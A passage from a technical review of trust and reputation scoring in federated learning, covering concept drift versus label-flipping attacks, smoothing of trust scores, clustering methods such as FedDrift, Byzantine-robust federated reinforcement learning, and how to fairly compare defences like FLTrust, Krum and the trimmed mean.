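With virtual or label drift, one model can often work under both the old and the new conditions, so the changed client's updates contain useful information that is lost when its weight is lowered. With real drift, the same input has different correct answers for different clients, and a single model can't give both. Lowering the changed client's weight protects the others but leaves that client with a model that is wrong for its data. Keeping its full weight produces a compromise that may not suit any of them.

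Real drift can also be identical to an attack. Peng and Tang simulate it by changing each label $y$ to $(y+1) \bmod R$, where $R$ is the number of classes. Younesi and colleagues use the same formula, with ten classes, for their label-flipping attack. FedDAA should therefore adapt to the same change that FLARE should suppress. The two cases differ only in why the labels changed, which the update doesn't show.

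*Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) accepts this overlap and classes labelling errors and changed data as unintentional poisoning, which the same drift detector should find along with deliberate attacks. This is reasonable for raising an alarm but a poor basis for an automatic penalty, because labelling errors need to be corrected, while the model needs to learn from a changed population.

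### How long the memory should be

Suppose a client's evidence varies around a fixed level with standard deviation $s$, independently each time. A moving average gives evidence from $j$ observations ago the weight $(1-a)a^j$, so the score's variance is

$$s^2(1-a)^2\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}a^{2j} = s^2\,\frac{1-a}{1+a},$$

and its standard deviation is $s\sqrt{(1-a)/(1+a)}$. After a sudden change in the evidence, the score has covered a fraction $1-a^n$ of the distance to its new level after $n$ observations. If the evidence changes steadily, the score runs $a/(1-a)$ observations behind it.

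| Memory factor $a$ | Noise in the score | Observations to cover 90% of a sudden change | Delay behind steady drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58$s$ | 4 | 1 observation |
| 0.9 | 0.23$s$ | 22 | 9 observations |
| 0.95 | 0.16$s$ | 45 | 19 observations |

A larger $a$ makes the server less likely to exclude an honest client because of noise, but slower to respond when the client's data change. Suppose the server excludes clients whose score is below 0.6, and an honest client's evidence averages 0.8 with $s=0.2$. If the noise is roughly normal, the client's score is below the cut-off about once in 24 observations with $a=0.5$, and about once in 150,000 with $a=0.9$. If the client's sensor then breaks and its evidence drops to an average of 0.3, the expected score falls below the cut-off after one observation with $a=0.5$ and after five with $a=0.9$.

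The same delay applies after the repair. With $a=0.9$, the client needs 22 good observations to regain 90% of the trust score it lost, or about 220 rounds if the server selects it in one round out of ten.

The formula also often overstates how much a long memory steadies the score, because an honest client's bad rounds tend to come together. A ward with unusual patients this week will probably have them next week too. If successive observations have a correlation of 0.8, the score's noise with $a=0.9$ rises from 0.23$s$ to 0.57$s$, about what $a=0.5$ gives with independent noise, but the score still responds as slowly as before.

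Seasonal changes in a client's data cause a further problem. If a yearly cycle covers 12 observations, a memory factor of 0.9 shrinks the swing in the score to about a fifth of the swing in the evidence. The score also reaches its lowest point about two observations after the data are most unusual, so the client loses some weight in months when its data are ordinary.

### How agreement discards rare data

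The effect of agreement can be strong even when no machine holds unusual data. In the experiment by Karimireddy and colleagues, the digit classifier trained with the median stopped at 75% accuracy without any attackers. They had shuffled the examples and divided them equally among 16 machines, and each gradient came from a single example. An average round had eight gradients from the most common digit, four from the next, and four from the other eight digits combined. Gradients from the same digit resemble one another, so the median lay among those from the common digits and the rest had no effect. The trimmed mean and centred clipping were not limited in this way because both still include rare gradients in an average.

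With shuffling, the rare gradients came from different machines each round. If one hospital held all the examples of a rare disease, those gradients would come from the same client every time, and a reputation score would accumulate the disagreement as it does for a persistent attacker. Suppose 16 hospitals have equal amounts of data, 15 have a score of 1, and this one has a score of 0.2. Its weight falls from 6.25% to 1.3%, as if it had lost four fifths of its patients.

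Larger batches would help in the shuffled experiment, because averaging many examples makes the machines' gradients more alike, but they don't help when a client's whole dataset is different.

Some scores add a direct penalty for unusual data. Badidi and Elharrouss (2026), in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Federated Aggregation for Privacy-Aware Multicentric Healthcare AI*, calculate trust as

$$0.65\,q + 0.20\,b + 0.15\,d .$$

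Here $q$ is the update's cosine similarity to the median update, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, $b$ measures how steady the length of the client's updates stays, and $d$ falls as the client's reported mix of labels departs from the overall mix. The method smooths this trust over rounds and multiplies it by the client's data size and by a quality factor, $0.1+0.9q$, so that one bad round can't remove a client's influence.

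The rule distinguishes a client that differs from one that opposes the rest. Compare three clients with equal data and steady updates, ignoring the smoothing:

| Client | Similarity to the median | $q$ | $d$ | Trust | Weight relative to the typical client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 100% |
| Holds two of ten classes | 0 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 35% |
| Sends reversed updates | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 9% |

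The honest specialist keeps about four times the attacker's weight but still loses almost two thirds of its own. Under Badidi and Elharrouss's formula and settings, $d$ is zero for a client that holds only one of ten equally common classes, although they write that legitimate differences lower $d$ without taking it to zero.

Their ablation, with 20% of clients sending reversed updates, also suggests that penalising unusual clients can lower accuracy. Removing a "deviation score" raised final accuracy on an image dataset from 36.0% to 37.4%, although training took 28.3 rounds instead of 13.3 to reach 90% of its final accuracy. The paper doesn't define "deviation score", which could mean the label penalty or the comparison with the median. Data differed between clients but didn't change over time.

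### Smoothing that adapts to variation

A fixed memory factor has to suit both stable and unstable periods. Adaptive Trust Score Scaling and Filtering (ATSSSF) instead changes the factor during training. Shepherd, Dagiuklas and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Aware Federated Learning for Secure Bone Healing Stage Interpretation in e-Health*, applied it to radio-frequency measurements of bone, which a classifier sorts into seven stages from fresh fracture to fully healed.

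Each round works as follows:

1. Every client trains and produces four measures of its model's performance: accuracy, precision, recall and F1, which combines precision and recall.
2. The server scores each client by its distance from the best and worst values in the round. A client that matches the best gets 1, and one that matches the worst gets 0.
3. The server combines the new score with the old one. New evidence starts with a weight of 0.3. If scores vary widely between clients, the server halves this weight. Otherwise it adds 0.05, up to a maximum of 1.
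4. It leaves out clients whose smoothed score is below 0.75, but never more than three per round, and readmits a client after two rounds above 0.75.

Step 2 scores clients relative to each other, so a client's score can change even when its own measures stay the same. Suppose the four measures move together and three clients have accuracies of 90%, 89% and 88%. They score 1, 0.5 and 0. If a broken client with 20% accuracy joins, the first three score 1, 0.99 and 0.97. When that client repairs its sensor and reaches 90%, the client at 88% is again the worst in the round and its score returns to 0. A hospital with slightly harder cases could therefore be excluded because another hospital improved. The limit of three exclusions reduces this harm, but if five clients are malicious, it also keeps two of them in the average.

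Step 3 lengthens the memory when clients disagree, which protects honest clients during a brief disturbance. Three unsettled rounds cut the weight of new evidence from 0.3 to 0.0375, a half-life of 18 observations. But a lasting change at several hospitals would also increase the variation among clients, so the server would respond most slowly when the change was real and widespread. Fourteen calm rounds raise the weight of new evidence from 0.3 to 1, which leaves no memory, so one bad round can then exclude a client with a perfect record.

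Shepherd and colleagues simulated 100 clients over 500 rounds. FedAvg reached 67.4% accuracy, while ATSSSF reached 73.8% without smoothing, 75.1% with fixed smoothing and 77.6% with adaptive smoothing. The paper doesn't report how much these figures vary between runs, so the 2.5-point difference is weak evidence that adaptive smoothing is better than fixed. Shepherd and colleagues also count lower variance in the trust scores as a benefit, but smoothing lowers the variance of any score, whether or not the score is accurate.

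These results don't test adaptation to drift, because the healing stages are labels for the classifier to recognise and no client's data move from one stage to the next during training. The measurements also came from controlled recordings instead of many patients, and Shepherd and colleagues artificially added the faults and the differences between clients.

### Transient disturbance and sustained instability

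The Agentic Trust Control Loop adds a supervisor to ATSSSF. Shepherd, Dagiuklas and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trust Coordination for Federated Learning through Adaptive Thresholding*, argue that a rule reacting to each measurement can't tell a passing disturbance from a lasting one. Their supervisor is a set of rules on the server, not a language model. It follows trust scores, the volatility of updates, participation and the trend in the shared model's loss, and assigns the whole system to one of three states:

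- **Normal:** the server carries on as before.
- **Degraded:** the server adjusts the exclusion threshold and the smoothing, and temporarily excludes clients with low trust.
- **Stabilising:** the server gradually relaxes both settings and readmits the clients it excluded.

Waiting for a pattern over several rounds is sensible, and gradual readmission lets a repaired client return. But the published algorithm doesn't define how much instability counts as degradation, or how far the settings should move. Nobody has tested it yet, and the paper reports only the results its designers expect, based on earlier work with ATSSSF.

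Even a perfect version would do little to distinguish honest clients whose data have changed from attackers, because both can cause disturbances that last equally long. A new scanner causes a sustained change, as does a persistent attack, while a loose cable and a single malicious update both cause a transient one. The single state is a further limitation, since one hospital's change might alter the settings for everyone or be too small to register.

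### Honest updates vary more early in training

Some variation in honest clients' updates comes from the training process rather than from their data. Younesi and colleagues found that the variance of honest updates was 2.3 times higher in early rounds than after convergence, so the standard deviation was about 1.5 times as large. If an operator sets an alarm at 2.5 standard deviations, measured late in training, and the noise is normally distributed, the alarm goes off for 1.2% of late observations but about 10% of early ones. Fixed thresholds such as HRA's are prone to this problem. FLARE's distance signal is less prone to it because it divides by the variation between clients.

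FLARE also multiplies the importance of consistency by 0.8 early in training and by 1.5 after convergence, although the softmax in the printed algorithm removes most of that difference. Giving consistency more importance later suits clients whose data stay the same. A client whose data change late in training has to learn again, so its updates may become as large and variable as early ones, just when consistency is meant to count most. Younesi and colleagues show noisy but honest clients whose reputations dip and recover, but the datasets in their tests don't change during training.

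### Grouping clients instead of lowering their weight

Research on drift treats a changed client as a member of a different group, not as a less reliable member of the same one. Jothimurugesan and colleagues point out that earlier methods suppressed updates from drifting clients, so the model never learned the new pattern. Their method, FedDrift, keeps several shared models. At each time step $\tau$, client $c$ measures the loss $\ell_{c,m}^{(\tau)}$ of every model $m$ on its new data. It reports drift if even the best model has become worse by more than a threshold $\delta$:

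$$\min_m \ell_{c,m}^{(\tau)} > \min_m \ell_{c,m}^{(\tau-1)} + \delta .$$

Suppose $\delta=0.2$ and the client's best loss last month was 0.30. On its new data, its old model has a loss of 0.90 and another group's model has a loss of 0.35. Since 0.35 is below $0.30+\delta=0.50$, the client joins the other group. If the other model's loss were 0.80, the client would start a new model alone.

FedDrift later merges models that turn out to serve the same pattern. If $L_{ij}$ is the loss of model $i$ on group $j$'s data, the distance between two groups is

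$$D(i,j)=\max(L_{ij}-L_{ii},\ L_{ji}-L_{jj},\ 0),$$

and the server merges them when it is below $\delta$. Old models remain available, so a client can return to one when a season comes round again.

Jothimurugesan and colleagues tested FedDrift on both real and simulated drift. The real data were satellite images of buildings and land use over 16 years, with five world regions as the clients. After a rise in single-unit houses in Africa in 2014, a single global model correctly classified 48% of African images and 66% of the others. FedDrift moved Africa to the model used for Oceania for two years and then gave it its own model. FedDrift's average accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 58.9% for the best alternative. On one simulated dataset, however, discarding all data older than one time step did slightly better than FedDrift, with 87.9% accuracy against 87.3%.

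Peng and Tang's method, FedDAA, also decides what a changed client should do with its old data. Each client sends the server a summary of the shared model's average output for each class, and the server groups these summaries. If a client's old and new summaries fall into different groups, the server concludes that real drift has occurred and the client trains only on new data. Otherwise the client trains on both old and new data. On three image datasets, FedDAA was 7.8 to 8.5 points more accurate than FedDrift, but Peng and Tang created all the drift by shifting labels, rotating images and changing the mix of classes.

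Later methods reassess only the clients that change. *FedDAG* (2026) monitors each client's mix of classes and, after a significant shift, recalculates that client's group without restarting training. This can miss real drift: if ten classes are equally common and every label moves up by one, the mix stays the same. *Clustered Federated Learning with Hierarchical Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and sets its threshold by trying values between 0.1 and 0.9. If a client with two classes moves from a 50/50 split to 90/10, the divergence is about 0.15 bits. A threshold of 0.1 would detect this change but 0.2 would miss it, so the operator needs examples of the drift that matters to choose a threshold.

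Grouping has costs that a trust weight doesn't:

- **Communication:** FedDrift sends every model to every client and needs all clients in every round, which suits hospitals better than phones.
- **Privacy:** a new model trained by one client goes to all the others.
- **Less data per model:** *Classifier Clustering and Feature Alignment for Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (2024) found that FedDrift fails to merge models for the same pattern when clients' data differ strongly, and that new models need time to train.
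- **Smaller majorities:** ten malicious clients are 10% of 100, but if all ten join a group with 12 honest members, they are 45% of it.

An operator who wants a single shared model can still group clients just for scoring. The server compares each hospital's update with those of similar hospitals, then aggregates all the updates together. This preserves the contribution of rare data under virtual or label drift, but it requires enough similar hospitals for comparison, which a hospital with a unique dataset doesn't have.

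### Resets, probation and minimum weights

If a server detects a change in a client's data, it can discard the client's past average and measure consistency from the new data onward. Detecting a change requires enough examples. If a model is right 80% of the time and the client tests it on 50 examples each month, the difference in measured accuracy between two months has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so a real drop of 10 points is hard to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 examples each month, the standard error is 1.8 points.

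When a client's behaviour changes, the server should reset the reference it uses to judge that client but keep the client's reputation score. If the score also returned to a newcomer's level, a client with a bad record could erase it by changing its behaviour. Clearing every record at fixed intervals has the same weakness, and Karimireddy and colleagues note that a method that does this is sensitive to its settings. They call the alternative, permanently removing clients, a high-risk decision.

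As a compromise, the server can put a changed client on probation, as it would a newcomer, scoring its updates but not yet aggregating them. Suppose an honest client passes a round's test 90% of the time and a faulty one 30%, independently each round. If the server requires two passes in a row, it readmits the honest client at the first attempt 81% of the time and the faulty one 9%. Requiring five lowers these figures to 59% and 0.2%. But if the server selects the client once every ten rounds, requiring five passes delays the use of its new data by about 50 rounds.

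Minimum weights avoid that delay but apply to malicious clients too. If 80 clients have a score of 1 and 20 malicious ones sit at a minimum of 0.1, the malicious clients hold 2.4% of the weight. A minimum of 0.5 would help a hospital with rare data much more, but it would also give the 20 malicious clients 11%. An operator who has confirmed that a hospital's unusual data are genuine can instead set a higher minimum for that hospital alone, and keep the limit on update length in case an attacker takes over the hospital's client.

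## Scoring reinforcement-learning agents, whose experience changes as they learn

A hospital's data change when it buys a new scanner or sees new patients. A robot that learns by trial and error changes its own data, because learning changes what it does, and what it does affects what it sees. Learning by trial and error is called reinforcement learning, and a client that trains this way is called an agent.

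### Policies, trajectories and returns

At each step, an agent observes a state $s$, such as a robot's sensor readings, and takes an action $a$, such as turning left. Its policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. One attempt at the task is an episode. It produces a trajectory $\tau$, which is the sequence of states and actions, and a reward $r_t$ after each step. The return adds up the rewards and counts later ones for less:

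$$R(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t .$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, rewards of 0, 0 and 1 give a return of 0.81.

Policy gradient methods increase the expected return $J(\theta)$ by moving the parameters in the direction

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Bigr],$$

which an agent estimates from a batch of its own trajectories. The effect is to make actions from high-return episodes more likely. Other methods learn a value function, an estimate of the return to expect. Q-learning, for example, stores a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state, and its policy picks the action with the highest value.

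*A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cheruiyot, Kiprotich et al., 2025) describes federated reinforcement learning, in which agents share parameters or gradients through a server and keep their trajectories private.

### Why learning changes the data

Suppose a robot's policy turns left at a junction half the time, so 100 episodes yield about 50 trajectories from the left-hand corridor. After some training, the policy turns left only 5% of the time, and the next 100 episodes yield about five. The data have changed even though the building is the same. This resembles virtual drift in supervised learning, except that the server causes it in every round by sending out a new policy.

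Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, correct for the change in policy when they combine gradients from an old policy and a new one. They multiply each trajectory's contribution by its probability under the old policy divided by its probability under the new one. If the old policy turns left with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.8, a trajectory with two left turns gets a weight of $0.25/0.64 \approx 0.39$. FLARE's consistency signal compares an agent's update with its own past updates without this correction, so an honest agent can look inconsistent just because the policy has improved.

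Exploration also lowers an agent's measured return, because the agent has to try actions that look worse to find better ones. A common method picks a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and the best-known action otherwise. Suppose two agents know the same 20-step route, with four possible actions at each step, and one wrong step ends the episode. An agent with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ completes the route in 86% of episodes. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an agent completes it in only 21%, although it knows the route equally well. A server that uses return as a signal should therefore request separate test episodes without exploration.

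### An explorer and an agent in an easy room

Agents A and B train in the same maze. A near exit gives a return of 1, and a far exit gives 10 but takes many correct turns to reach. Agent A always uses the near exit. Agent B explores, gets lost in 19 of 20 episodes and reaches the far exit once. Agent C trains in an empty room, where walking straight ahead always gives 10.

| Agent | Average return | Weight in proportion to return | Updates |
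|---|---|---|---|
| A, near exit | 1.0 | 8.7% | Short and steady |
| B, exploring | 0.5 | 4.3% | Mostly zero, then one very long |
| C, empty room | 10.0 | 87.0% | Short and steady |

Only B has learned to reach the far exit, yet it gets the lowest weight. Its other signals look bad too. In the basic policy gradient, an episode with a return of 0 contributes nothing. If each round lasts five episodes, B's update is zero in three rounds out of four. In the fourth, it is much longer than the other clients' updates, so a distance signal treats it as an outlier. FLARE's length limit would also shorten it to the median length, which is close to zero because A and C have little left to learn.

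### Selecting agents by reward

An agent's return, its total reward over an episode, can still be a useful signal when all agents face the same task. In *Reward-based participant selection for improving federated reinforcement learning* (Lee, 2022), each agent reports its return from the latest episode. The server first checks which agents are able to take part, given their battery level, connection and history. It then ranks the eligible agents by return, selects a fixed share from the top, and averages their models with equal weights.

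Lee tested this with four to ten agents on CartPole, a simulation in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 for every step the pole stays up. With 75% of agents selected, the average number of episodes needed to exceed a score of 400 fell from 366 to 288, and the number needed to exceed 450 fell from 780 to 520. Selecting the top 50% was slower at first than the existing method with 75%, but overtook it later. Lee explains that early on, no agent's experience is much better than another's, so using more of it matters most.

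These results provide little evidence about which agents to trust. All agents start each episode with the same shared policy, so differences in a single episode's reward come largely from chance, and the server selects good episodes more than good agents. It also relies on self-reported rewards, so an agent can get selected every time by reporting a high reward. Lee left the study of agents in very different environments to future work.

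Haider and Mason (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Aggregation for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Microgrid Energy Coordination*, simulated five dairy farms that charge batteries from a shared grid connection. Weighting farms by reward worked better than plain averaging, but a farm can earn a high reward while helping to overload the grid. Their best rule subtracts a penalty for this:

$$w_i \propto \max\bigl(\epsilon,\ z_i - \min_j z_j\bigr), \qquad z_i = R_i - \alpha V_i ,$$

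where $R_i$ is the farm's average reward, $V_i$ its estimated share of the overload and $\epsilon$ a small constant. A coordinator that sees all the farms' actions calculates $V_i$, so farms don't report it themselves. Subtracting the lowest score exaggerates small differences, however. Five farms with scores of −10.0, −10.1, −10.2, −10.3 and −10.4 get weights of about 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%.

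Agents that learn only from stored records can't test their policies. *Federated Ensemble-Directed Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) weights each such agent by $e^{\beta J_i}$ times its number of examples, where $J_i$ is the return that the agent's own value function predicts. With $\beta=1$, raising the predicted return by 2 points multiplies the weight by 7.4, whether or not the prediction is correct.

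### Environments of different difficulty

Tun, Thwal and colleagues provide the clearest test of return as a weight in *Beyond Easy Clients* (2026). They trained eight simulated robots to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Four robots had an empty arena, two had 20 randomly placed pillars, and two had a fixed grid of 25 pillars. In a second experiment, one of the two grid robots was defective and moved at random during training. The table gives the shared policy's average success rate in five environments, including two in which no robot had trained.

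| Weighting | All robots healthy | One robot defective |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (FedAvg) | 68.7% | 55.0% |
| Return | 57.9% | 67.0% |
| Growth since the robot's own last round (FGRL) | 56.3% | 36.9% |
| Improvement and difficulty (FedDIA) | 75.5% | 75.6% |

Weighting by return lost almost 11 points when every robot worked and gained 12 when one didn't. An operator who doesn't know whether any robot is defective can't tell which effect to expect. When all the robots worked, this weighting gave more influence to those in the empty arena, which had little left to learn, and success in the grid was 35.9%, compared with 61.4% under equal weights. Haider and Mason's farms had similar demand and the same prices, which may be why reward weighting helped there.

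Return weighting did better with a defective robot than without one, which is odd, and Tun and colleagues don't explain it. Returns in this task can be negative, so the weights need some adjustment to stay positive. If that adjustment sets the lowest return to zero, a defective robot would have the lowest return, leaving the healthy grid robot with more weight.

FedDIA, the method that Tun and colleagues propose, measures how much each robot improves the policy it received. The robot tests the shared policy for 200 episodes before training and its own policy for another 200 afterwards, and reports the average returns $r_i^{\text{pre}}$ and $r_i^{\text{post}}$. The server calculates

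$$c_i^I = \text{norm}\bigl(\max(0,\ r_i^{\text{post}} - r_i^{\text{pre}})\bigr), \qquad c_i^D = 1 - \text{norm}(r_i^{\text{pre}}),$$

where norm rescales the values so that the lowest in the round is 0 and the highest is 1. The weights are then proportional to $\exp\bigl(c_i^I(1 + c_i^D)\bigr)$. A robot that doesn't improve gets the minimum weight, however hard its environment. Among robots that improve equally, those for which the shared policy works badly get more.

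Unlike FGRL, FedDIA measures every robot's improvement from the same starting policy, so the improvements are on the same scale. FGRL also shares parts of the model that the other methods keep local, so its poor results may not come only from how it weights clients. The evidence for the difficulty bonus is also weak. In a smaller test, adding the bonus raised the success rate from 29.6% to 36.4%, but the standard deviations were about 8 percentage points.

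Even with 200 episodes per test, the difference between two measured success rates has a standard error of about 5 percentage points if the policy succeeds half the time. Late in training, real improvements may be smaller than that. Because FedDIA rescales the largest improvement to 1 in every round, it can then favour whichever robot had the luckiest test. Averaging over rounds would reduce this noise, but a robot that has stopped improving would keep its high weight for longer.

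FedDIA's setting included no malicious robots, and the method doesn't verify what robots report. If one of eight robots falsely claims an enormous improvement from a very low starting return, the rescaling pushes the others' scores close to zero and gives that robot about 51% of the weight. A low score also doesn't mean that a robot is faulty, since a healthy robot that has mastered its environment gets one too. The server can use the scores to set weights, but shouldn't use them to exclude robots.

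### CAESAR

Sometimes no single policy suits every environment. Suppose one agent has learned Q-values of −1 and +1 for two actions, and another, in an environment with the rewards reversed, has learned +1 and −1. Averaging gives 0 for both actions, which helps neither agent. *CAESAR* (Mak, Fan and colleagues, 2024) therefore builds a separate average for each agent. The server has no record of which agents share an environment, so it looks for agents whose Q-values are moving closer together.

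For every pair of agents $i$ and $j$, it stores a probability $p_{ij}$ of using $j$'s values to help $i$. Each federated update then has four steps:

1. The server measures the average difference between the two agents' Q-values. If it has shrunk by more than a threshold $\xi$ since the last update, $p_{ij}$ rises by a fixed step $\delta$. Otherwise it falls by $\delta$.
2. For each agent, the server draws a group of other agents using these probabilities.
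3. It keeps only those with a higher return than the agent they are supposed to help.
4. It averages their values and moves the agent's own values towards the result.

The best-performing agent has nobody left after step 3 and should simply keep its own values, a case the printed algorithm doesn't cover.

Mak and colleagues tested each part separately with 20 Q-learning agents, ten in each of two environments. In a simple one-dimensional world with rewards reversed in the second environment, drawing agents by convergence alone almost always excluded those from the wrong environment after 4,000 of the 10,000 steps. It also excluded the two fastest learners in the first environment, because their values were moving away from everyone else's. The other eight learned from one another and settled on wrong values. A trust score based on agreement could fail in the same way.

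Choosing which agents to copy by return alone failed when one environment was much easier than the other. In FrozenLake, agents cross a grid without falling into holes. Agents on a hard map copied successful agents from an easy map, whose preferred first move often led into a hole on the hard map. Average performance was about 0.5, worse than when each agent learned alone. CAESAR did well on these maps, on maps of similar difficulty and on identical maps.

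The probability $p_{ij}$ works much like a reputation, but it applies to a pair of agents, so an agent can be a good source for some agents and a bad one for others. It tracks convergence rather than agreement, so it also falls once two agents have identical values and can't get any closer. CAESAR keeps a table of values for every state, and Mak and colleagues left continuous control, which most robots need, to later work. Their tests included no faulty or malicious agents.

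### FedPG-BR and its filter

Fan and colleagues designed FedPG-BR for agents that may be faulty or malicious. They explicitly assume that fewer than half of the agents are bad in any round, that all agents work in copies of the same environment, and that the server is honest and has its own copy. They also assume that a constant $\sigma$ limits how far the gradient from any single trajectory can be from the true gradient.

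In each round, every agent sends a policy gradient estimated from $B$ trajectories. With $K$ agents, the server filters them as follows:

1. It finds the gradients that have more than half of all gradients within a distance of $2\sigma\sqrt{V/B}$, where $V = 2\log(2K/\delta)$ and $\delta$ is a small probability that honest gradients are further apart than this.
2. From these, it picks the one closest to their average.
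3. It accepts every gradient within the same distance of that one.
4. If it has accepted fewer than $(1-\alpha)K$, where $\alpha$ is the assumed share of bad agents, it starts again with a distance of $2\sigma$.

With ten agents, 100 trajectories per agent and $\delta=0.0002$, the first distance is $0.96\sigma$. Four times as many trajectories would halve it. With the wider distance, the filter always accepts every honest gradient, and any bad gradient it accepts is at most $3\sigma$ from the true one.

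The filter compares agents only within a round, which avoids the problem of changing experience. All honest agents have just received the same policy, so learning changes their data in the same way. This works only if their environments match. A robot in an empty arena and one in a grid would send different gradients even with the same policy.

For an average squared gradient of at most $\epsilon$, Fan and colleagues prove that each agent needs on the order of

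$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^{5/3}K^{2/3}} + \frac{\alpha^{4/3}}{\epsilon^{5/3}}$$

trajectories. Ignoring constants, each of ten honest agents needs about 22% as many trajectories as an agent learning alone. If three of the ten are bad, this rises to 42%. The second term doesn't shrink as more agents join.

FedPG-BR was tested on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with ten agents, three of them bad. In separate tests, the bad agents sent random noise, acted at random, or sent reversed gradients multiplied by 2.5. In all three tests, FedPG-BR learned about as well as with ten good agents. Plain averaging did worse than a single agent learning alone, and it didn't learn at all when the bad agents acted at random. FedPG-BR lost only a little performance when the three bad agents knew its filter and worked together to stay within the filter's limits.

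### A version without a central server

*Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for a trusted server. In its method, DecByzPG, agents combine one another's gradients with a robust aggregation rule, then run an agreement procedure to keep their policies close together. Removing the server lowers the share of bad agents the method can tolerate from less than half to less than a quarter.

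ByzPG, the centralised version, makes a more realistic assumption, limiting the variance of the gradients instead of strictly limiting every trajectory's gradient. Adding agents now also reduces both terms in the number of trajectories each agent needs. Ignoring constants, each of ten agents needs 10% as many trajectories as an agent learning alone, or 27% if three of the ten are bad.

Jordan and colleagues allow the set of bad agents to change each round. Like Karimireddy and colleagues, they note that a record of past behaviour doesn't help in that case.

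### Voting between separately trained policies

*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) showed that earlier robust rules, including FedPG-BR, can fail against attacks designed for them. Its defence divides the agents into $K$ groups using a fixed function of their identities, and each group trains its own policy with a robust aggregation rule. When the system acts, each policy proposes an action. The system takes the most common proposal if the actions are separate choices, or the geometric median of the proposals if they are continuous, such as a speed.

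A bad agent can affect only its own group's vote. If the winning action has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$, the decision stays the same with up to about $(v_1 - v_2)/2$ bad agents. Five groups that all agree can therefore tolerate two bad agents. A three-to-two vote has no such guarantee, because one bad agent could reverse it.

In the main experiments, nine of 30 agents were malicious, far more than this guarantee covers. The defence still worked with robust rules inside the groups, and with FedPG-BR it kept the full reward of 500 on CartPole under attack. These rules probably explain the result. A random group of six has a malicious majority only 4.9% of the time, and three of the five groups would have to fail to change a unanimous vote. The system remained vulnerable with plain averaging inside the groups.

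Fang and colleagues also added random noise to rewards to represent different environments, and the defence still worked. This is a mild test, because the noise doesn't change which actions are best. If the environments really differed, honest groups might disagree, which would shrink the majorities and weaken the guarantee. Each policy also learns from only a fifth of the agents.

### How much direct evidence exists

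There is very little direct evidence on trust scores for agents whose experience changes as they learn. The closest studies each leave out something that a reputation would have to handle:

| Method | Score carried between rounds | Different environments | Faulty or malicious agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based selection | No | No | None |
| CAESAR | Yes, for pairs | Yes | None |
| FedDIA | No | Yes | One defective of eight |
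| FedPG-BR | No | No | Three of ten |
| Voting between policies | No | Noisy rewards only | Nine of 30 |

Searches of work up to 2026 found no test of a running reputation on reinforcement-learning agents under faults or attacks. *FedMHAR* and *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* use learned controllers, but their clients train ordinary classifiers.

A useful experiment would put an exploring agent, an agent that has mastered an easy environment and an agent with a broken motor in the same federation, and check whether only the broken agent's reputation falls. A server with a simulator, such as FedPG-BR's, could also avoid self-reported returns by running each agent's policy in several simulated environments, with exploration turned off, and measuring its improvement over the shared policy. This takes computing time, and an agent whose real environment differs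 from all the simulated ones could still look useless.

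## Comparing trust weighting with defences built for a stated threat

Papers that propose a trust score usually report that it beats Krum, the median and the trimmed mean by a wide margin. Part of that margin can come from the design of the test.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of defences means little unless each one faces the same attack from the same clients on the same data split. In *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, Shrestha and Joshi (2026) controlled more conditions than most. In each of their five runs, every method had the same data split, malicious clients, participation schedule and order of training examples.

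This matching matters because chance has a large effect. Under their attack, plain averaging's final accuracy had a mean of 72.8% over the five runs and a standard deviation of 32.8 percentage points. If two methods varied that much and ran on separate random draws, the difference between their means would have a standard error of about 21 points. Five matched runs are still few. An exact two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks how consistently one method beats another, can't give a p-value below 0.0625 with five pairs, even if one method wins every time.

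A test also needs a baseline without attackers, because a defence can reduce accuracy more than the attack it prevents. Cao and colleagues found that without attackers, Krum reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, compared with 84% for plain averaging.

The rival methods need sensible settings too. Shrestha and Joshi's trimmed mean drops only the highest and lowest of ten values, although 10 of their 50 clients are malicious. If the server draws ten clients at random, it gets two or more malicious ones in about 65% of rounds, so dropping two or three values from each end would have been fairer. Cao and colleagues instead gave Krum and the trimmed mean the exact number of attackers, which a real operator wouldn't know.

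If a trust score uses labelled validation data and the defences it is compared with do not, any advantage may come more from the data than from the scoring method. Evaluators should also count how many honest updates the server rejects or down-weights, because average accuracy can stay high even when the server ignores the only hospital that treats a rare disease.

### FLTrust against Krum, the trimmed mean and the median

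The FLTrust paper tested its method on images of handwritten digits (MNIST, split among clients in two ways), clothing and tissue samples, on CIFAR-10, and on sensor readings from the phones of 30 people. Most tests had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Every client took part in every round, and the server had a root dataset of 100 examples.

Two of the attacks target particular rules. Let $g$ be the aggregate without the attack, $g'$ the aggregate with it, and $s$ the vector of plus and minus signs of $g$'s entries. The attacker, who sees every honest update, chooses malicious updates that maximise

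$$s^\top (g - g'),$$

which pushes the model as far as possible in the wrong direction. The Krum attack solves this problem for Krum, the Trim attack solves it for the trimmed mean and the median, and an adaptive attack tries to solve it for FLTrust. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | FedAvg | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
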